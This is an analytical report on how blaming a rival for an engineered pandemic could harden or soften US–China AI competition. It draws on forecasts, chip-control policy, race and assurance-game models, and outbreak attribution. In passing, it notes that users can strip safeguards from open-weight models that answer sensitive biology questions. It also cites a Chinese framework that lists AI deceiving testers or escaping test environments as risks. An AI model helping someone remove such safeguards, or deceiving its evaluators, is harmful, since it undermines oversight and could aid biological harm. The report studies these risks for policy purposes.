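# Blame for an Engineered Pandemic and the US–China AI Rivalry

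## What the question is and where the US–China AI rivalry stands

An engineered pandemic is one caused by a pathogen that people deliberately altered or built, whether it escaped by accident or someone released it on purpose. If a deadly outbreak began and officials in Washington or Beijing suspected the other country's laboratories, weapons programme or AI models, that suspicion could change how the two governments compete over artificial intelligence.

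There are two competing views of how the rivalry would change. One is that blame would harden it. Leaders who believed the other side had killed their citizens, or had hidden how they died, would find restraint hard to defend at home, and a faster AI programme would look like self-protection. The other is that the shared danger would lead to joint controls, meaning restraints, notifications or safeguards that both states accept, rather than controls that one imposes on the other. A virus crosses borders whoever made it, so a government that has just watched one spread has reason to want rules for the other country's laboratories as well as its own.

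Both could happen at once. With no outbreak to prompt either step, the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI risks, and in November the US Commerce Department cut back Chinese companies' access to rented American chips.

### Outbreaks, charges and the odds

Attribution means establishing, with a stated level of confidence, where an outbreak came from and who was responsible. Blame means holding a party responsible in public or in policy, which a government can do long before attribution succeeds, or without it. What a government can fairly blame a rival for depends on how the outbreak began.

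| Kind of outbreak | What happened | Charges that could be true |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | A virus passed from animals to people outside any laboratory | Concealment |
| Accident with a natural virus | Researchers collected or grew an unaltered virus and it escaped | Accident, concealment, enabling |
| Accident with an engineered virus | Researchers altered or built a virus and it escaped | Accident, concealment, enabling |
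| Deliberate release | Someone spread a pathogen, natural or engineered, on purpose | Attack, concealment, enabling |

Enabling means contributing to an outbreak without causing it, for example through lax laboratories, funding, or help from an AI model. Concealment is strictly a form of enabling, but it deserves to be treated as a separate suspicion because it can occur with an outbreak of any origin. The lab-leak hypothesis, that COVID-19 began with a research-related accident in Wuhan, fits either of the two accident rows. It does not imply that anyone engineered the virus or meant it as a weapon.

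The same outbreak can lead to several charges, and the choice among them matters as much as the facts because each calls for a different remedy. Imagine that an altered influenza virus spreads from a city with a large virology institute, and that local officials wait three weeks before telling anyone abroad. A foreign government that calls this an accident will ask for laboratory inspections and perhaps compensation. One that focuses on the delay will ask for a duty to notify. If its intelligence officers think the institute worked for the army, it may call the outbreak an attack, and military retaliation becomes possible. If they think the researchers designed the alteration with the help of an AI model, the dispute will shift to the company that built the model and the chips used to train it.

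Estimates of the risk of a human-caused pandemic differ mainly in what they count. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% a year if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and the institute reported that one model appeared to have reached that level already. If those rates held for a decade, the cumulative risks would be about 3% and 14%.

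The institute's earlier *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) considered a much more severe event, in which an engineered pathogen kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100. Specialists gave this a median probability of 3%, and the practised forecasters 0.8%. These are judgements made without past cases to draw on, and the gap between the two groups shows how much they depend on who is asked. Neither study's estimates include natural epidemics that one government wrongly blames on another, so a blame crisis over a pandemic is more likely than a human-caused pandemic.

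### Who leads in AI, and by how much

American companies build the leading models. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into one index of capability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The main Chinese developers are the start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and large technology groups such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Most of them release their best models as open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters.

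The US government's own tests point to a similar gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) then rated GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, as about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out the previous December. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. The test did not check whether the answers were right. The finding could still be used to support a charge of enabling after an outbreak, since users who run an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its safeguards.

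For much of 2026 the gap between Chinese and American AI seemed to be closing. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached third place in July on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's ranking, although newer American models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September, as The Korea Times reported in *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Epoch AI estimated that from January the best open-weight models, a group in which Chinese developers are prominent, were on average only four months behind closed ones. In October a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst said the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by just 3% on a test called LiveBench, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The 3% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the difference between the two scores,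 81.1 and 83.4, is a poor measure of how many months of work separate the models, and only three of the top 15 models on the test were Chinese.

By late November the gap was widening again. Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which set Chinese models back slightly, so not all of the gap is new. The article also reported estimates that the lag could grow to nine months.

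China's lag of six or seven months is surprisingly small given how unequal the two countries' resources are. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) explains it with a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank. The leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones. That advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past. The institute estimates that Chinese laboratories recover about half of this, or 6.5 months, through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. ChinaTalk concedes that there is little evidence for the 6.5-month figure. It would also add two months to the American lead, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while before releasing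 them.

The United States and China are already in dispute over alleged covert wrongdoing by Chinese AI companies. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of malicious campaigns to copy American models through distillation, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the accusation groundless, as The Straits Times reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

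### What the chip controls do

Export controls are government limits on selling goods or technology abroad, here chiefly advanced chips and the machines that make them. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. Until late 2026 the ban covered shipping chips but not renting them, so Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The Hindustan Times article *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented computing made up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips a further fifth.

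In mid-November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close the loophole. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that anyone who knows that controlled chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company with a Chinese parent more than a set amount of computing power must first obtain a licence. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later starts to serve such a customer. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing because US officials see a higher risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere.

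A week before the rule was announced, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Members of Congress were already pressing for tighter controls, so the scandal probably sped up a change that was already coming. On the day of the announcement, President Trump left for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping, and spoke of a very good relationship with China.

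The controls quickly affected Chinese laboratories. Tencent's president told analysts that training of its models would slow, and the Hindustan Times expects start-ups to suffer most because they have no other business to support them. But the controls may not constrain China for long. The bank UBS thinks Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the H200, a less advanced Nvidia chip that Washington allows China to buy, so that Chinese companies will use domestic ones.

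### Whether it is a race

American officials often describe the AI rivalry with China as a race. The White House's AI plan is titled "Winning the Race", and *China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks.

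*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that makes a lead of months seem so important. On this view, AI systems will at some point do most AI research themselves. The leader's progress will then speed up its further progress, and a small lead will grow until nobody can close it. The leader can then use its systems to develop weapons and defences, perhaps including a defence against nuclear missiles, and disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. The doctrine assumes that the lead compounds and that people stay in control of the systems. Someone who doubts the first assumption has little reason to care about a lead of months. Doubting the second is a reason to fear the winner's systems as much as the rival's.

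Chinese officials reject the framing. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow its most advanced work and said a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. A Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that spreading threat narratives and engaging in "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Beijing had reason to distrust the proposal because it paired the slowdown with a block on chip sales and other measures to keep the American lead. He said Chinese officials would consider how it disadvantaged them as well as how it improved safety. Chinese officials do acknowledge the dangers, and a government framework lists AI that improves itself, deceives its testers or breaks out of test environments among the risks, although the framework is guidance without legal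 force.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a narrative of a race has taken hold in the United States, while China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They warn that the United States could provoke the contest it fears, and then lose it, stumble into war, or lose control of the technology. ChinaTalk's analysis supports part of this view. It estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones, instead of six or seven, if they could not follow them. An American slowdown would leave Chinese laboratories less to follow, so they would be less likely to keep up their present speed and take the lead. If so, the claim that the United States cannot pause because China will not is much weaker.

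There is also evidence against the argument. Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the established companies that explicitly aim at superintelligence. When Elon Musk predicted in June that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's best model by early 2027, the head of Z.ai replied that it would happen sooner. A government that is behind and wants the other side to lift its controls also has little to lose by rejecting the word "race". The record supports a narrower claim. Companies in both countries compete hard on models and chips, but the belief that whoever arrives first will hold power permanently is much better documented among Americans. An American government that blamed China for a pandemic would therefore already have an argument for haste. It is less clear what a Chinese government that blamed the United States would do with its AI programme.

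Nobody has yet established that any pandemic was engineered, and official inquiries have not settled the origin of COVID-19, the nearest case. The evidence on how blame would affect the AI rivalry is therefore indirect. This report begins with theory and formal models of races, then covers forensic science, which bears on whether investigators could trace an outbreak to its source or tell whether an AI model had helped cause it. Next come earlier accusations of biological attack and the record of COVID-19. The report then covers surveys and experiments on how people react to hypothetical attacks, exercises that put officials and experts through simulated crises, and what the two governments have been willing to sign.

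## How blame for an outbreak could change AI policy, in theory

The best-known theories of rivalry between states imply that blame for a pandemic would make cooperation on AI harder, but that under some conditions a shared disaster would make it easier.

The harmful path would begin with officials suspecting the rival of causing or hiding an outbreak. The public would grow angry and want someone punished. Leaders would begin to assume the worst about everything the rival does and to treat AI as a matter of national survival. Laboratories on both sides would then take less care and lose contact with each other. This process could stop at any step, and theory explains some of the steps better than others.

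### Suspicion and anger

The political scientist Robert Jervis began his article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) with a story about hunters from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Every hunter would rather share a stag than catch a rabbit alone, but if one man leaves his post to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes and the men who stayed get nothing. So a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will go after a rabbit, even though they would all rather share the stag. If he voices his doubt, the others expect him to leave and become more likely to leave themselves, which gives him more reason to go.

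An accusation over an outbreak would work in the same way, whether or not it was true. If American officials said that a new influenza virus came from a Chinese army laboratory, Chinese officials who knew of no such laboratory would still expect sanctions and an end to scientific cooperation. They might stop sharing virus samples before the Americans did, and American officials could then take this as a sign of guilt. The same could happen in reverse if Beijing accused an American laboratory.

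Anger is a separate step because an angry government wants different things from a frightened one. A frightened government wants to be safe, and it has less reason to add weapons or controls once it feels safe. An angry one may accept losses of its own to make the rival suffer. Theorists have written less about how anger turns into policy. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), cites a suggestion by the political scientist Barry Buzan that governments used to put military threats ahead of all others because they came quickly and with "a sense of outrage at unfair play".

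An outbreak that people believed to be deliberate would come suddenly and cause outrage. An accident would be just as sudden but would probably cause less outrage, at least until evidence of concealment came out. People might also be angry at their own government, for example if it had helped fund the laboratory. Researchers have used survey experiments to test whether blame for an attack makes people want retribution.

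### Reading the rival's motives

A security dilemma arises when steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet, British leaders called it an offensive weapon. They overlooked that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British navy.

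AI is easy to misread in the same way. A model that helps design a vaccine may also help someone alter a virus, and an outsider can't tell from the model which use its owner intends. AI is also hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count it like planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about which is ahead.

The dilemma gets worse when leaders do not know they are in one. Jervis describes a state that is sure of its own peaceful aims and assumes its rival is sure of them too. If the rival objects to the state's weapons, the state concludes that the rival must be planning an attack, since an innocent state would have nothing to fear. In his example, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty that any country that felt threatened by the treaty should remember the biblical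 line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them.

Both governments could make this mistake after an outbreak. American officials who saw tighter chip controls as plain self-defence might take Chinese protests as evidence of bad intent. Chinese officials who refused foreign inspectors to protect military secrets might assume that Washington understood why, and might see further pressure as an attempt to humiliate them.

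A government also responds faster and more harshly to the same event if it already sees the other state as an adversary. After the First World War, France considered Germany more dangerous than Britain did, kept a larger army and moved quickly against any German assertiveness. Jervis thinks this may have hurt the French in the 1920s, because policies like theirs can set off the rivalry they are meant to prevent. Writers on international relations call this the spiral model. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) summarises it as the idea that states seeking only security can still drive each other into competition.

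Neither government would start out trusting the other. In War on the Rocks's *Triumph or Procrastination?* (2026), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University says China suspects that American talk of AI safety is a way to lock it into second place. On the American side, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations has written that China has little willingness to make or keep firm international commitments on AI safety, according to The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* (2026). An outbreak could reinforce both suspicions.

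Besides the danger of a spiral, there is the danger that a leader who is too quick to see a security dilemma may mistake an aggressor for a state acting out of fear, as Jervis argues Britain did with Hitler. Whether reassurance is the right response to an outbreak would therefore depend on what the rival is accused of. A government that only wants to be safe could have a laboratory accident, or panic and try to hide one, but it would not launch a deliberate attack. A government with good evidence of such an attack would be right to doubt that its rival's aims were defensive.

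### How suspicion could spread between AI and biology

A dispute about a virus could become a dispute about AI if suspicion in one part of a rivalry spills over into others. Nathan Paxton argues that it does in *Trump-Xi Summit*, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative published during the leaders' meeting in September 2026. He leads the Washington non-profit's work on biological policy.

Paxton argues that it is hard to tell whether a state wants biological weapons, because the same equipment and knowledge serve medicine and warfare. Observers can infer almost nothing about a state's intent from its tools, so they have to judge it from the state's wider strategy. Meanwhile, American politicians and AI executives want to keep China away from the best AI, while leading voices in the field put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 to 25%. Chinese leaders who hear both claims may see their exclusion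 as a threat, whatever reassurance Washington gives. They might then also revise their view of what the United States intends to do with biology.

Paxton offers this as a conjecture about how Chinese perceptions may change. It rests on a claim from an earlier book by Jervis that leaders generally assume the worst of each other. Paxton's argument begins with AI and ends with bioweapons, the reverse of the order that matters after an outbreak, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the order. If leaders infer intent from the whole relationship, a belief that the rival has released a pathogen, or hidden an accident, should also make its AI programme look more dangerous.

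If suspicion runs both ways, an outbreak could harden AI policy even if AI had nothing to do with it. American officials who blamed China for a leaked virus might see Chinese biology models as part of a weapons programme and restrict chip exports further. Chinese officials would then have more reason to think that the United States wanted them defenceless, and might look again at American biological research. Tension over AI before an outbreak would also make each government quicker to blame the other for the first unexplained cluster of cases.

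Such a loop doesn't have to grow without limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of suspicion about biology adds half a unit of suspicion about AI, and vice versa. If an outbreak initially raises suspicion about biology by one unit, the total rise in that suspicion will be about 1.3 units (1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 and so on). If each unit adds 0.9 units instead, the total will be about 5.3. Weak links would barely change the outcome, while strong ones would make the AI rivalry the main way an outbreak did harm. Paxton doesn't estimate how strong the links are.

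### When AI becomes a matter of survival

Securitization is the process by which leaders come to treat an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they kept the traditional idea that security is about survival, but argued that threats could arise in any of five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal and political. They studied how people turn an issue into a threat, rather than which issues really are threats.

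They borrowed the idea of a speech act from the philosophy of language. Someone who makes a promise or names a ship does something by speaking. Wæver argues that an official who calls a development a security problem likewise claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to stop it. The description does not have to be true to have this effect, and Wæver warns that people in power can use it to take control of an issue for their own purposes.

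The US government already defends its AI chip controls on security grounds. A deadly outbreak with someone to blame would add urgency and a target for punishment. An American president could cite it to justify taking over parts of the AI industry, dropping safety reviews that slowed it, or barring contact between American and Chinese researchers. Chinese leaders could put their laboratories under military direction and keep test results secret. All of these steps would be hard to defend as ordinary policy but much easier to defend as emergency measures.

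Wæver's account also helps explain why a government might answer a biological threat with a measure against AI. States have often made threats in whichever sector gave them the best options, and a response often, though not always, has to come in the same sector. Few governments would want to retaliate with a biological weapon, but American control over advanced chips gives Washington a way to hurt China quickly without military force. Beijing's nearest equivalent is its control over rare earths, the metals that electronics makers depend on. Blame could therefore fall on AI partly because governments already have tools in that sector for punishing a rival.

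Leaders could name the pathogen, rather than the rival, as the threat to survival. The exceptional measures might then include foreign inspectors in military laboratories, or limits on AI models that both governments enforce. But Wæver himself argues that the concept of security still centres on defence and the state, so framing an issue as a security matter evokes threat and defence and gives the state a leading role. Leaders who called a virus a threat to national security would therefore have to work against the usual meaning of their words to argue for joint controls.

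### A model of the race

In the last steps of the path, the rivals take less care and have less contact with each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of taking less care. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in an AI disaster.

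Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds the rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams and that each knows the other's capability. Call the leader's advantage in capability *d*, its safety level *s*, and the runner-up's enmity *e*. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*, so overtaking is worth slightly less than *s* − *d* to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − *e*, so staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays only if

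*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues find that it therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. The table shows this level for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of an AI disaster | Safety level the runner-up is ready to accept |
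|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |

Doubling enmity halves the leader's safety, even though neither side gets better at building AI. As the last column shows, a runner-up that sees its rival's victory as no better than a disaster has nothing to lose by dropping all precautions, and the leader has to respond by cutting some of its own. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows how to convert an American lead of seven months into the model's units, and no survey measures enmity on this scale.

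#### Whose anger matters

In the model every team has the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the runner-up's. The leader cuts safety because it fears the runner-up is desperate enough to overtake it. American companies lead in AI, so by this formula alone, American laboratories would not become less careful if the American public blamed China for an outbreak. Safety would fall if the Chinese side became more hostile, either because Beijing blamed the United States for the outbreak or because American punishment made China more afraid of an American victory.

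The leader's own anger starts to matter when the leader is unsure how hostile the runner-up is, one of the refinements that Armstrong and colleagues mention but don't work out. Suppose the leader has an advantage of 0.2, has to choose its safety level first, and doesn't know whether the runner-up's enmity is 0.25 or 1. A safety level of 0.8 keeps the leader ahead of a mild rival but lets a hostile one overtake, while 0.2 keeps it ahead of both.

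If the leader considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster, the cautious choice is worth 0.8 to it against a mild rival and nothing against a hostile one, while the risky choice is worth 0.2 against either. The leader will cut its safety to 0.2 once it thinks the chance of a mild rival is below one in four. A leader with an enmity of only 0.25 would never cut that far. If it chose caution and a hostile rival overtook it, the rival's project would still have about a 60% chance of success, so the leader would value that outcome at 0.45, more than the risky choice. Blame would therefore reduce safety most if it made the leader both angrier and more pessimistic about the rival.

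#### Controls that widen the lead

The formula can also support tougher policy. Chip controls can slow the runner-up, and a bigger lead allows more safety. If an outbreak doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, and new controls doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4. An American official could reasonably argue that the controls had offset the added enmity.

That argument depends on the lead lasting as long as the enmity. If Chinese chipmakers expand as fast as UBS expects, the effect of controls on the lead might fade within a few years, while a belief that the other side had killed thousands of people could last for decades. The controls could also add to the runner-up's enmity.

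Merging laboratories would work in a similar way. In the simplest version of the model, where no team knows anyone's capability, safety depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, and falls as that product rises. Going from four teams to two would therefore offset a doubling of enmity. A government that responded to an outbreak by merging its AI companies into one national project might reduce competition at home while increasing it abroad.

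#### Less contact

Cutting contact could make the race less dangerous, because Armstrong and colleagues found that more information tends to make it more dangerous. They compare a race in which all teams know each other's capability with one in which each team knows only its own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when the ranges of possible capability and possible safety are equally wide.

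| Enmity | Each team knows both capabilities | Each team knows only its own |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 23% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 56% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% |

In this model, losing contact does harm when enmity is low, because a team that is well ahead but can't see its rival doesn't know it could be careful and still win. The harm disappears at an enmity of 1, and if capability matters more than risk-taking, secrecy lowers the chance of disaster. When the range of capability is twice as wide and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 42% if both teams can see each other and 33% if they can't.

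By this reasoning, a break in contact after an outbreak might do little harm if relations were already as bad as they could be. But besides revealing who is ahead, contact can help build the trust that teams would need to reach an agreement, and the authors note that secrecy can get in the way of this. The secretive teams in their model also know the range a rival's capability must fall within. Officials in Washington and Beijing would have to guess both the capability and the range, and an angry government is likely to guess high.

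#### What the model leaves out

Teams in the model cannot opt out of the race, form a pact or punish a team that takes risks. The model has one race with one winner, and enmity stays fixed. Readers on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion titled *ai arms race*, suggested adding a government regulator. They also noted that some kinds of safety make an AI system work better, which weakens the assumption that precautions only slow a team down. If some safety work improves a system enough to offset the time it takes, a team under pressure would still do it, and the safety levels in the table are too low.

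The model also assumes that the prize is real. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that a growing sense of an arms race could be enough to do harm, by discouraging precautions, drawing money into autonomous weapons, and making countries less willing to cooperate on matters outside AI. If that cooperation included disease surveillance, a harsher AI race would also make the next outbreak harder to detect and trace.

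### When restraint would pay

The race model has no place for cooperation, so the hopeful view uses the model of Rousseau's hunters instead. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each player wants to cooperate if assured that the other will. Suppose the United States and China must each choose between racing ahead with AI and holding back under joint controls. The payoffs below are invented, and the first number in each cell is the American one.

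| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each government does best when both hold back, for a payoff of 4, and worst when it holds back alone, for a payoff of 0. Racing gives it 3 if the other holds back and 2 if the other races. Let *p* be one government's trust in the other, measured as the probability it gives to the other holding back. Its average payoff is 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is at least as good as racing when *p* is at least 2/3.

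Suppose that an outbreak frightens both governments about what uncontrolled AI could do in biology, and the value of mutual racing falls from 2 to 0.5. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), and restraint is at least as good if trust is at least 1/3. A government can therefore justify restraint with less trust in the other side, because mutual racing has become so much worse.

Blame lowers trust between the US and China, while shared fear lowers the amount of trust they need for restraint. The outcome depends on which falls more. The next table shows some possible combinations.

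| Situation | Value of mutual racing | Trust needed | Actual trust | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outbreak | 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 | Race |
| Strong shared fear, mild blame | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.4 | Hold back |
| Strong shared fear, severe blame | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.2 | Race |
| Weak shared fear, mild blame | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Race |

The example starts with trust too low for either government to hold back, because that seems closest to the present. Bresnick judged after the September summit that neither government was interested in slowing AI development. If so, blame can do less damage than it would between friendly states, since the two are already racing, and a severe shock might on balance improve the chances of an agreement. But trust has to pass the threshold in both governments. If it is 0.4 in Washington and 0.2 in Beijing after the outbreak, only the United States would hold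 back, and it would end up with the worst outcome.

#### Which fear the outbreak causes

The hopeful result assumes that the outbreak makes an AI race between the two countries look worse. This is plausible if investigators find that someone used an AI model to design the pathogen, especially if that person worked for neither government. McGuire doubts Chinese commitments, but wrote that a biological weapon made by a non-state group with AI could be catastrophic for both countries, and that dealing with such risks will take cooperation in the long run. An accident that had nothing to do with AI would give leaders much less reason to slow AI development, and they might even want to speed it up to get vaccines sooner.

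An outbreak could also make leaders more afraid of being the only one to hold back. Jervis considers this fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. He cites the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was strong enough to survive if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would mean near-certain catastrophe. A government that believed its rival had already used a pathogen would probably share the supporters' view. If the payoff for holding back alone drops from 0 to −2, while mutual racing is still worth only 0.5, the trust needed for restraint rises from 1/3 to about 0.71, which is higher than before the outbreak. An outbreak blamed on the rival would therefore cause both fear of the pathogen, which favours restraint, and fear of the rival, which favours racing.

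#### If one side would rather win

The assurance game assumes that both governments like mutual restraint best. People who hold the dominance doctrine, that a small lead could become permanent, think racing alone is the best outcome. If racing alone is worth 5 in the example instead of 3, and the other payoffs are as they were before the outbreak, racing is the better choice at every level of trust. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

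Shared fear does not solve the problem if the outbreak makes mutual racing the worst outcome, worth −1, while racing alone is still worth 5. Jervis notes that the game then becomes Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will not back down. Trust now encourages racing instead of restraint, because a government that is more than 50% sure that its rival will hold back does better by racing. The government that seems less frightened by the outbreak could press the other for concessions, so both would have a reason to hide their fear.

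An American or Chinese leader's response to an outbreak would depend partly on whether they believe anyone can win the AI race permanently. Joint controls are more likely if both governments doubt it.

#### How trust could recover

Jervis suggests several ways to make restraint safer for governments that would hold back if they expected their rival to do the same. Inspection gives each side warning if the other starts to cheat. Splitting a large agreement into small steps limits what either side can lose at each step and lets each see how the other behaved before going further. A state can also reduce what its rival would lose by being betrayed. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a less vulnerable rival would be less nervous. After an outbreak, sharing vaccines and detection methods could have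 a similar effect, since a country that can defend itself against a pathogen has less to fear from trusting its rival.

Promises alone would mean little at such a time, because a guilty government would make them too. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, examines when states can overcome mistrust through costly signals, meaning gestures that involve real risk or sacrifice. His main finding is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Opening a suspected laboratory to foreign scientists could be such a signal, because a government hiding a weapons programme would have far more to lose than an innocent one. Refusal would be harder to interpret, because an innocent government might also keep inspectors out if it expected them to spy on other work, or expected its rival to blame it whatever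 they found.

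## Whether an outbreak can be traced to its source

Before investigators can attribute an outbreak to a rival they suspect, they have to determine whether anyone altered the pathogen, which laboratory or group it came from, and whether someone released it on purpose. Each kind of evidence helps answer some of these questions but hardly helps with others.

| Question | Genetic evidence | Evidence from patients and places | Intelligence |
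|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone alter it? | Comparison with natural relatives | Very little | Laboratory notebooks, grant proposals, staff accounts |
| Where did it come from? | A match with stored samples or with a designer's habits | First cases among laboratory staff, or near a farm or market | Inventories, health records, intercepted messages |
| Was the release deliberate? | Almost nothing | Outbreaks in several unconnected places at once | Orders, plans, a claim of responsibility |

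The virus's genome is usually the first evidence available. *Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing*, a white paper from China's State Council Information Office (2025), reports that the COVID-19 virus was identified on 8 January 2020 and its genome delivered to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 12 January, less than two weeks after the first public notice of the outbreak. Biologists can compare a new genome with its known relatives within days. A stretch that is very unlikely to have arisen naturally would be strong evidence of engineering. The absence of such a stretch is much weaker evidence of a natural origin, because mutations that arise in a laboratory can look like those that arise in animals, and an unaltered virus that escaped from a laboratory freezer would look entirely natural.

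Evidence from patients depends on finding the earliest cases, which doctors often miss. Intelligence is the only evidence that regularly bears on intent, since a virus's genome would be the same whether it was released by accident or in an attack. But intelligence agencies keep their sources secret, so foreign governments cannot check their conclusions and have little reason to accept them.

### Matching DNA to its designer

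Genetic engineering attribution uses software to predict which laboratory designed a piece of DNA. Genetic engineers can usually reach the same result in many ways, and their choices depend on their training, habits and available materials. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (2020) calls the combination of these choices a "methodological signature". Often no single choice is distinctive. The software learns from thousands of sequences whose makers are known, then ranks the laboratories most likely to have made a sequence outside that set.

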